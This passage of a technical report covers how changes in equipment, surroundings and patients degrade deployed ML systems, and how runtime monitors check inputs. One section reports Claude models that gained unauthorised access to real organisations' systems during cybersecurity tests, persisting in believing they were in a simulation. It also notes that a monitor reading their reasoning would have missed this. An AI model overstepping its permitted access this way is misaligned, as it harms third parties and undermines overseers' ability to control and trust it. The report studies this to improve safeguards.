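The system could still tell cancers from healthy cases. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. When they counted only cancers that screening had found, the AUC was 0.98 for both the old and the new mammograms. The figure for the new mammograms is based on just 73 cancers, but it suggests that scores for cancers and healthy cases had risen together and that the old threshold no longer suited them.

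It is less certain how much of this was due to equipment. The direct evidence is the comparison of the two Hologic models on the older images. Other changes over the seven or eight years cannot explain that difference, although the two machines screened different women. The team names three likely sources of drift in the London deployment: the introduction of the newer Hologic machine, human readers who had become less inclined to recall healthy women, and differences in the mix of cases. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

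Stricter human readers widen the gap between the reader and the AI, but they cannot raise the AI's recall rate, because the AI scores the images without them. A different mix of cases could raise it, but probably not by much. Cancers made up 0.79% of the deployment cases, so even doubling them would add less than one percentage point. Women attending for the first time had an AI recall rate of 7.1% in the older data, so more first-time visitors would not explain a rate above 11% either. The newer machine is therefore the most likely main cause, especially as its AI recall rate of 10.9% in the older data is close to the rates in London. However, the rate was 73% higher in the direct comparison, which is less than the doubling the paper attributes to a change of machine.

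### Separating the machine from the patients

One way to avoid the problem during a study is to pause changes to the machines. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested another mammography system on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The service paused hardware and software changes during the study because earlier work had suggested that they could affect the AI. The AI still flagged 14.6% of cases, up from 13.0% in an earlier evaluation at the same site. The team suggests that natural variation or a software change made before the study began may explain the increase. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system first, but time and governance constraints prevented it. A screening service can pause changes for a few months, but it cannot postpone repairs and updates for years.

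Comparing sites that use different machines is easier but less conclusive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a Norwegian study of 100,000 examinations on Siemens machines and 100,000 on Hologic machines. An AI system put 3.3% of the Siemens examinations and 6.7% of the Hologic ones in its highest category of breast density. The difference matters because dense tissue can hide tumours, and screening programmes may use density to decide who gets an additional MRI scan. But the machines were in different centres, and the women screened on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities, so the machines, the women or both could account for the difference.

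### The same picture under different camera settings

A laboratory can hold the subject constant and change only the capture conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues did this with a camera, a large screen and two ceiling lamps in a dark room. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 categories and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on and off. They varied three settings:

- ISO controls the sensor's sensitivity. A higher value brightens the picture but can add noise.
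- Shutter speed determines how long light reaches the sensor. A longer exposure is brighter but blurs anything that moves.
- Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wider one lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus.

They also took pictures with the camera's automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures but only 50.2% of the photographs with manual settings and 32.2% of those with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting it reached 80.1%, although the team could identify that setting only because it knew the correct answers. The accuracy of DINOv2-g, a much larger model, fell from 94.7% on the originals to 84.3% with automatic exposure.

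The team then tried five detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. Developers had mostly designed such detectors to flag new content, such as an object outside the model's categories. A dim photograph of a goldfish shows a familiar object, just less clearly. The detectors' scores for the photographs spread across the whole range from familiar to unusual, so no threshold could cleanly separate the photographs from the originals.

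Rejecting every altered photograph would have discarded many correct answers, as with the brightened pictures that Guérin and colleagues tested. Baek and colleagues therefore checked whether the detectors could separate correct answers from errors. ViM, the best of the five at detecting new content, did badly. It scored the photographs as more familiar under the camera settings where the model got almost everything wrong. An older method that uses only the model's highest class probability did better. A detector's success with new kinds of objects is weak evidence that it will detect the effects of a badly set camera.

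Software distortions were also a poor substitute for real changes in capture. Training ResNet-50 with strong digital distortions raised its accuracy on a benchmark of similar distortions from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. Training it on real photographs taken with varied settings raised its ImageNet-ES accuracy to 55.8%. An assessor should therefore ask whether a developer's robustness tests used real devices or only edited files. ImageNet-ES is itself limited because it consists of photographs of images on a screen, and a glowing screen does not reflect room light the way skin or a road sign does.

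A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, addresses this with 192,000 photographs of subjects that do not emit light, taken under six lighting conditions. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with Lens, a method that changes the camera's settings instead of the model. The camera photographs a scene with several settings, the model classifies each picture, and Lens keeps the one classified with the highest confidence. Lens raised average accuracy across 12 versions of image classifiers from 59.8% with automatic exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

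Some of the pictures Lens chose were so dark or bright that people would struggle to make out details. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, but a model may perform better on different ones. People therefore can't reliably judge whether a camera suits a model by looking at sample photographs.

A model can also be confident and wrong. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, instead choose several captures whose internal representations in the model most resemble those of ordinary images like its training data, then combine the model's predictions by voting. With CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, this gave 87.85% accuracy on ImageNet-ES, compared with 58.17% for the best method that worked only on automatic-exposure pictures after capture. The difference supports the earlier point that software can do little to recover detail the sensor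 never recorded.

Multiple captures take time, and trying all 27 manual settings took 2.41 seconds per scene. Im and colleagues recommend their approach for static environments where precision is critical, such as inspection or fixed security cameras. It would suit mammography poorly because each additional exposure adds radiation.

### What to record about the equipment

If nobody records when a machine changed, an assessor may be unable to explain a jump in the scores. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals describe their typical inputs when they accept a model and compare later inputs with that baseline. It advises recording the equipment manufacturer, the imaging protocol, the radiation dose and patient demographics. The Hologic results show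 that the manufacturer's name is not enough. A fuller log would include the following.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Device model and an identifier for each unit | A difference between two models from one manufacturer, or a single faulty unit |
| Version of the firmware (the device's built-in software) and of the image-processing software | A jump on the date of an update |
| Protocol and settings, such as dose or exposure time | A change in how staff use the same machine |
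| Regular calibration images of a fixed object | A change in the equipment while the patients are changing too |
| Dates of cleaning, repair and replacement of parts | Gradual deterioration, or a jump after servicing |
| Inputs that the system failed to process | A fault that removes cases from the statistics |

Brady and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such records help. A hospital with several CT scanners notices that its AI has become worse at finding bleeding in the brain. Using the records, it traces the problem to one scanner and finds that it began after a software upgrade or a change of protocol. If the records didn't identify the scanner, the good results from the other machines would dilute the bad ones.

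Much of this information is in the DICOM header, a block of data stored with each medical image. The societies warn that headers may be incomplete and that the names of image series vary. An assessor should check how often each field is blank before relying on it, and get maintenance dates from the engineers.

Calibration images are especially useful because the subject stays the same. For mammography, staff can image a phantom, an artificial object that stands in for a breast, and de Vries and colleagues suggest realistic phantoms for monitoring AI. The phantom has to resemble real tissue closely, because a change that affects the scores of real breasts might not affect those of a plain plastic block. The assessor can also rerun the model on a fixed set of stored image files. If the stored files get the same scores as before but new images of the phantom do not, the equipment has changed.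 If the scores of the stored files change, the model or the software that runs it has changed.

Changes in phone cameras are harder to track. The developer of a skin app can record the phone model and system version with each photograph, and does not need the serial number, which could identify the owner. But thousands of users will not photograph a test card every week. The developer could instead keep a few popular phone models and use them to photograph the same test card and some artificial skin samples after every system update. These tests would not detect a scratched or greasy lens on a user's own phone.

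The societies recommend re-evaluating models at least once a year and repeating local validation after any relevant change to the AI software or connected equipment. The second rule matters more here because a hospital that relied on the annual check alone could use the wrong threshold for almost a year after an update.

### Aligning new scores with old ones

Once an assessor knows that a new machine has moved the scores, the next task is to correct them. Suppose that a model's scores for healthy women follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 recalls 5% of them. A new machine then adds 0.3 to every score, so a woman now exceeds the threshold if her score on the old machine would have exceeded 1.345:

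P(Z + 0.3 > 1.645) = P(Z > 1.345) ≈ 0.089

The system now recalls 8.9% of healthy women instead of 5%, although the order of their scores is the same as before.

Raising the threshold to 1.945 would fix this example. Real equipment may move high scores more than low ones, however, so Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct the whole distribution. Their method needs no diagnoses from the new machine:

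1. Run the model on a reference set of images from the old equipment and on a recent set from the new equipment. For each set, calculate what share of the scores lies at or below each value.
2. Fit a curve of straight segments that links each new score to the reference score with the same rank.
3. Convert every later score from the new equipment with this curve, then apply the old threshold.

If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, the corrected score is:

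s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

In the example, a score of 1.945 on the new machine is higher than 95% of the new scores. The reference score with that rank is 1.645, so the method converts 1.945 to 1.645, and the recall rate returns to 5%.

Alignment was tested on a mammography classifier whose threshold had been set on images from a Hologic scanner. The measure was Youden's index, which is sensitivity (the share of cancers the model flags) plus specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) minus 1. The index is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Alignment improved it substantially on only one of three scanners, an IMS Giotto in Hungary, where it rose from 0.295 to 0.651. The index fell slightly on a Siemens scanner, from 0.599 to 0.594, and on a GE scanner, from 0.644 to 0.640. For those two, alignment brought sensitivity and specificity closer to the intended balance, but one lost about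 as much as the other gained.

When doctors read the score as a risk, alignment is better than moving the threshold, because a new threshold doesn't correct the scores themselves. On an unfamiliar scanner, alignment reduced the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual frequency of cancer from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference images.

As few as 250 cases from the new scanner, which a busy screening site can collect in days, were enough for good results. Roschewitz and colleagues fit a separate curve for each scanner. In the worked example, a clinic that examines half its healthy patients on each machine could keep the overall recall rate at 5% with a single threshold of about 1.81. But it would recall about 3.5% of women on the old machine and 6.5% on the new one, and miss more cancers on the old machine.

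The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images of an existing scanner. The simulated site examined 250 women a week, and the method fitted its curve to images from the previous two weeks. In the first week after an update, the curve is therefore based only on images from before the update, and in the second week half the images still predate it. The method adapted quickly, but a site that knows the date of an update can prepare for it.

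Alignment relies on two assumptions. The first is that the model still ranks cases about as well as before. Alignment keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help if a new machine blurs cancers until they look like healthy tissue. The second is that disease is about as common in the recent set as in the reference set. If it is more common in the recent set, alignment corrects for the extra high scores of sick people as if the machine had caused them.

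For example, suppose that 1% of women have cancer and that their scores average 3, with the same spread as healthy women's scores. The table compares results per 10,000 women for the new machine at this cancer rate and for the old machine if the rate rises to 5%.

| Situation | Recalled without alignment | Cancers missed | Recalled with alignment | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, 1% with cancer | 586 | 9 | 586 | 9 |
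| New machine, 1% with cancer | 979 | 5 | 586 | 9 |
| Old machine, 5% with cancer | 931 | 44 | 586 | 90 |

The new machine and the rise in cancer have similar effects on the number of recalls, and alignment returns both to 586. With the new machine, alignment spares almost 400 women an unnecessary recall but causes four cancers to be missed, which is the balance the clinic originally chose. With the rise in cancer, it more than doubles the number of missed cancers, and the change doesn't show in the recall rate, which stays steady. A fivefold rise is extreme for general screening, but it could happen at a clinic that starts taking referrals of women with symptoms.

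Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the new frequency of disease is known, an assessor can resample the reference set to match it. They advise against automatically correcting a shift of unknown cause without further investigation. They suggest monitoring patient characteristics and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, to allow time to look for other causes.

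The uncorrected scores can help with that investigation. In the example, the new machine moves the median score by 0.3, while the rise in cancer moves it by only about 0.05 because it mostly adds scores at the top. Real shifts can combine both effects, so the equipment log is also valuable. If scores jump on one machine on the day of its update and its phantom images also shift, the machine is the likely cause. If scores rise on every machine with no recorded equipment change, the patients are more likely to have changed. A site that uses alignment should keep the original scores, because the corrected ones will look normal in either case.

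## Changes in the physical, social and software surroundings

A system can fail when conditions around it change, even if its users and equipment stay the same. Fog may settle on a road, a new disease may send many patients to a hospital, or a program may have a network connection that its developers thought they had closed. An assessor can often detect such changes in the inputs, but can usually learn more by measuring the conditions directly.

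### Turning conditions into variables

A program can check a condition such as "use in good weather" only after someone replaces the phrase with quantities, units and limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The paper lists what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the outside conditions each ability depends on. It then traces the events that could lead to a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and turns the conditions that contribute to those events, such as poor light or a wet surface, into variables.

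Rain, for example, is measured in centimetres per hour, with "light" rain below 0.25 and "heavy" rain from 0.77 upwards. Fog is measured by visibility in five bands, the worst being below 60 metres. Light is measured in lux, the unit of illumination. The number matters more than the label, because "sunlight" in the table starts at about 108 lux, and a well-lit office at around 500 lux would qualify.

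Let v_i(t, p) be the value of variable i at time t and place p, and let l_i and u_i be its lower and upper limits. The system is within its stated conditions if, for every i:

l_i ≤ v_i(t, p) ≤ u_i

A variable without a natural order, such as road type, has a list of permitted values instead of a range. The table gives examples for several kinds of system. The limits are invented, although those for rain and fog follow the bands above.

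| Condition | Variable | Example of a permitted range | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux | At least 1,000 | Light sensor, time of sunset |
| Rain | Centimetres per hour | Below 0.25 | Rain sensor, weather radar |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | At least 805 | Roadside sensor, weather station |
| Road type | Category on a map | Motorway with no closure | Road authority's list of closures |
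| Season | Date | Months that the test data cover | Calendar, temperature |
| Disease prevalence | Share of admitted patients who test positive | Below 2% | Laboratory results, public-health reports |
| Network access | Addresses the program can reach | One approved address | Connection attempts, traffic log |

The checks in the last column do not rely on the model's own input. This is useful because a condition that harms the model's performance may also be harder to detect from that input. For example, software can estimate how foggy it is from a camera image, but fog degrades the image used for the estimate.

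External feeds also have weaknesses. A weather station ten kilometres away may miss fog in a valley, and the date is a poor guide to road conditions when it snows in April. A feed can also arrive late or stop, so the developer has to decide in advance how old a reading may be and what the system does without one. If the system treats missing readings as normal, it will assume good weather for as long as a sensor is broken.

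### A pedestrian detector approved for daylight

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), requires developers to monitor all key assumptions about a system and its surroundings throughout operation, and to reduce the risk if one of them fails. In one example, the developers of a self-driving car assume that it will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight. Such an assumption may come from the sensors' capabilities, past use, or the training and test data. The developers record it along with a minimum light level, and the car hands control back to a human driver when the light it measures falls below that level.

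A detector's performance declines gradually as the light dims, so developers have to set the limit by testing it at many light levels. They have to find the lowest level at which it still meets its safety requirement, then add a margin for sensor error and for the time the driver needs to take over.

The light fades over many minutes at dusk, so the driver has plenty of time to take over, but a tunnel is harder because the light drops suddenly. Suppose a driver needs eight seconds to take over and the car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. If the car alerts the driver only when its light sensor registers the darkness, it will travel 200 metres into the tunnel using a detector that nobody has approved for those conditions. With a map that marks tunnels, the car can alert the driver before the entrance.

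Bridges and trees cause the opposite problem, because they darken the road only for a moment and can trigger unnecessary requests for the driver to take over. Waiting three seconds before each request would prevent most of these interruptions, but in an unmapped tunnel the car would travel another 75 metres before alerting the driver. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that relying on sensor data from other systems over external networks may slow a component's output unacceptably. Handing back control works only if someone in the car is ready to take it.

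### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) works in reduced visibility. FSD drives under human supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. It includes a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor.

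NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings when it reviewed Tesla's responses, and limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused undercounting. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it estimated would cover about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

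Tesla introduced the degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so a disagreement between the two can be a useful warning, which a camera-only system lacks. The late alerts are consistent with this weakness, although they don't prove that radar would have prevented the crashes. Tesla has since updated the detection system, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

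In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Its questions are a good model for an assessor, though the request is not a finding that the cars are defective. The agency asked which reduced-visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise at all, and how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also divided the system's response into three intervals: from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognises it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

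These intervals add up. If a car at 108 km/h took two seconds to recognise fog and one second to issue an alert, and the driver then took three seconds to start braking, the car would travel 180 metres into the fog before braking began. The system would still pass a test that measured only whether it eventually recognised the fog.

The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Wipers may deal with ordinary rain, and headlights with darkness. A rain gauge measures only part of what matters, because the same rainfall is more dangerous for a car with worn wipers.

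### Waymo and closed motorway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so they must recognise closed roads themselves. In April 2026 they drove past signs and into closed construction zones in the Phoenix area six times, and on 18 May seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

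NHTSA reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. This removed a value from the list of permitted road types in the table above. The restriction is easy to enforce because freeways are mapped and their locations rarely change. Waymo began to update the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall record *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

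On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

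A feed of planned closures from the road authority could provide an independent check. But crews start late, finish early and move their cones, so the car also needs to recognise a closure from its own sensors. The cautious rule is to treat the lane as closed if either source indicates it, though this causes some unnecessary detours.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the entries into construction zones in spring: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car might have detected the zone correctly and still driven in. An assessor therefore needs to test how the system responds to a condition as well as whether it detects it.

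Waymo's overall record is good. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by a US research institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, counting only the kinds of crashes that people typically report to the police. A system can do well on average and still fail repeatedly in a rare condition, because most of the miles in the average are driven on ordinary roads.

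### Hospital alerts during COVID-19

Social surroundings include who comes to a hospital, why they come and what the staff do with a model's output. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These predictions are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which vary between hospitals and depend on demand and capacity. When beds run short, a ward may admit only sicker patients than it did the month before. The number of free beds is then a relevant variable, although it describes the hospital rather than the patient.

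Many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020 because there were too many.

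The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% before the pandemic to 21% during it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients stayed away, but that alone cannot explain the increase. If 35 of every 100 patients had stayed away, all of them without alerts, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 9 in 65, or about 14%. The rest of the increase must come from patients who were sicker or had a different illness. COVID-19 can cause fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis.

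The alert counts show that the staff's workload per patient had more than doubled, but not how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. A hospital could have anticipated the change from other data, such as positive tests, cancelled operations and bed occupancy. Any of these would have been a reason to review the alerts before staff started to ignore them, although none would have provided a corrected threshold.

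Staff behaviour can change too. For a cancer-screening system, Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to record how far an independent clinician checks the output. If a busy clinic stops doing this check, the model's inputs and scores stay the same while more of its errors reach patients. The clinic could monitor how often clinicians overrule the model and how long they spend on each case.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

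The surroundings of a program that acts on other computers include every machine it can reach. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers, using exercises with a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the models connected.

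The earliest known incident dates from January 2026. Anthropic found the first three only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection.

The assumed environment was wrong in more than one way. The network was open, so a target that a model could reach might not be part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. The prompts did not list the systems in scope, so a model that accepted the description of the environment had little other information about which systems were part of the exercise.

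A check before each run should have confirmed that the environment could reach only the addresses it needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks partners to block all outside connections by default except the one to the model, and to have someone verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for other routes. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of describing the environment, because an instruction still applies if the description turns out to be false.

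The models themselves did not reliably judge whether their surroundings were real. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and suggested that the models had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. In September, it withdrew that reading and said the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

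Separate copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual outputs from the test without the preceding context. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A check is weak if it depends on the thing it is supposed to check. A record of network traffic would have shown the connections regardless of what the model wrote about them.

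When Anthropic first searched for further cases, it reviewed the runs in which it believed internet access was possible. It was wrong about which runs these were, and it missed a set of transcripts. A second search looked for traces of internet access in about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

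### Combinations and unlisted conditions

Separate limits often allow combinations of values that are not acceptable. A car may handle a wet road under cloud and a dry road under a low sun, but a low sun on a wet road can fill the camera with reflected glare. Both values are within their limits, so the formula above would raise no alarm.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide six of their variables into 21 bands: two for the vehicle's lights, five for outside light, three for rain, five for fog, three for snow and three for speed. In principle, five well-chosen drives could include every band at least once. But there are 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations, and testing each one 30 times would take 40,500 drives. Some combinations are rare or impossible, and developers can prioritize the combinations that their hazard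 analysis identifies as dangerous. Even so, a system described as "tested in fog, rain and darkness" may never have been tested in all three together.

One remedy is to let one limit depend on another, as EASA's definition of an ODD allows. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learn such rules from simulated drives. One rule limits speed to about 44 km/h only when the sun is above a certain angle and the values for fog and the vehicle's lights are within certain ranges. Such rules need human review. As printed, this one conflicts with another, which permits speeds above 57 km/h if there is little enough rain. The same paper proposes using a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate from current measurements how likely the system is to behave safely. The estimate can account for the combined effect of several moderate problems, but it can be no better than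 the evidence about those combinations.

Conditions that nobody listed in advance are even harder to monitor. A hospital that installed sepsis alerts in 2019, for example, had no reason to set a permitted range for COVID-19. Anthropic says it had never run a test with a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has now added such a test.

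Developers often extend their lists in this way, after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A system may also respond incorrectly to a condition that is on the list. In July, the head of NHTSA had written to the industry about driverless cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026), all of which are easy to foresee.

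In some surroundings, developers can avoid the problem by forbidding everything they haven't explicitly allowed. They can set a network to block every address except one, for example, without having to anticipate the others. This approach doesn't work on roads or in hospitals. A car cannot refuse every scene that differs from its test drives, because every scene differs in some way, and a hospital cannot turn away patients with a disease that is new to its software. In these settings, assessors depend on signs they can detect without identifying the condition, such as a sudden rise in alerts, more frequent interventions by staff, reports of near misses, or inputs that look unlike earlier ones.

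## Checking each input as it arrives

A check on a single input runs while the system is in use, so it can stop an answer before anyone acts on it. The skin app could ask for another photograph, and an aircraft could switch from its landing camera to other instruments. The check has to work without access to the correct answer, and often within a fraction of a second.

### Before, at and inside the model

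Dario and colleagues divide these checks, which engineers call runtime monitors, into three types. They illustrate each type with their runway-finding model, whose output other software uses to work out the aircraft's position.

Rules on operating conditions, like those in the previous section, compare measurements with the limits in the ODD. Engineers write these rules explicitly, so they can verify them and an authority can certify them.

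Statistical checks of the input also run before the model, but their limits come from the training data. Software learns the normal range of brightness or contrast and rejects images outside it. Such a check can reject images from a dirty lens even if nobody listed dirt as a condition.

Checks of the model run after it has at least partly processed the input. They test for signs of failure in its internal values or output, such as low confidence or a runway that disappears from one image to the next.

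Many published "OOD detectors" belong to this last type because they use the model's internal values or output. Dario and colleagues prefer not to call them OOD detectors. An odd internal value can result from an odd input or from the model processing an ordinary input incorrectly, and the detector cannot distinguish between the two.

EASA's guidance also distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal description of the scene. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, engineers have established methods for the first two but not the third. The paper's check for missing internal features, mentioned earlier, is meant to fill that gap.

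### Four ways to score an input

The simplest statistical check is a quantile test. Let b be an image's average brightness and F(b) the share of training images that are no brighter. With a cut-off of 1% at each end, the monitor rejects the image if

F(b) < 0.01 or F(b) > 0.99

The test rejects an image that would rank among the darkest 1% or the brightest 1% of the training images. This cut-off guarantees some false alarms. A monitor that applied the test to four unrelated properties would reject about 7.8% of images from the same source as the training data.

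The other three scores need access to the model. A classifier first calculates a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the maximum softmax score is the largest of them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

maximum softmax score = max_k p_k

A monitor can reject inputs for which the model's highest softmax probability, its confidence in its top answer, is low. But softmax only compares the classes with one another. A classifier for skin conditions can therefore give a photograph of a carpet a high score if it fits one condition much better than the rest, even if it fits none of them well.

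The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

It is high if at least one class fits well in absolute terms. Suppose that a model gives one image the logits 8, 4 and 3 and another the logits 3, −1 and −2. The differences are the same, so both images get a maximum softmax score of 0.976. Their energy scores are 8.02 and 3.02, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 would reject only the second. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, so that a high energy means an unusual input.)

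The Mahalanobis distance uses features, the numbers with which a model represents an input internally. If h(x) is the list of features for input x, μ is their average over the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, relative to the normal spread of the data. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, while one with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9. For either feature alone, −2 is as common as 2, but the second combination almost never occurs. For a classifier, the monitor can calculate a separate average for each class and use the distance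 to the nearest one.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything lets no errors through but makes the system useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore propose three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves expected safety. Residual hazard is the remaining gap between the monitored system and one with a perfect model. Availability cost is how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job.

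In the simplest case, every wrong answer is equally dangerous and every rejection makes the system safe. Each measure is then a share of all inputs:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Residual hazard | Safety gain |
| Model is correct | Normal operation | Availability cost |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so the monitor can only change how that total is divided between them.

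The general definitions also cover errors that differ in importance. For a driving system, overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than overlooking one in the road. The safety gain can be negative, for instance if false alarms make a car brake hard on a motorway. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for a car's perception system.

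### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type with a small, fast object detector. Only 64% of the original training images lay inside the stated operating conditions, and they discarded the rest. They trained the detector on 6,410 images from 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images from 79 other runways.

The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. It accepted an image only if the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path with a slope of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within limits for sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records for the monitor to check.

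The second monitor applied quantile tests to brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The third checked the detector's internal values. During training, the team had enclosed the values from correct detections in a set of boxes, and the monitor rejected an image if the values it produced fell outside all of them.

An answer counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or marked an area whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the total area the two covered. The more common threshold is 50%, so some of the "wrong" answers may be runways that the detector found but outlined imprecisely.

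| Monitors | Wrong and rejected (safety gain) | Wrong and accepted (residual hazard) | Correct but rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
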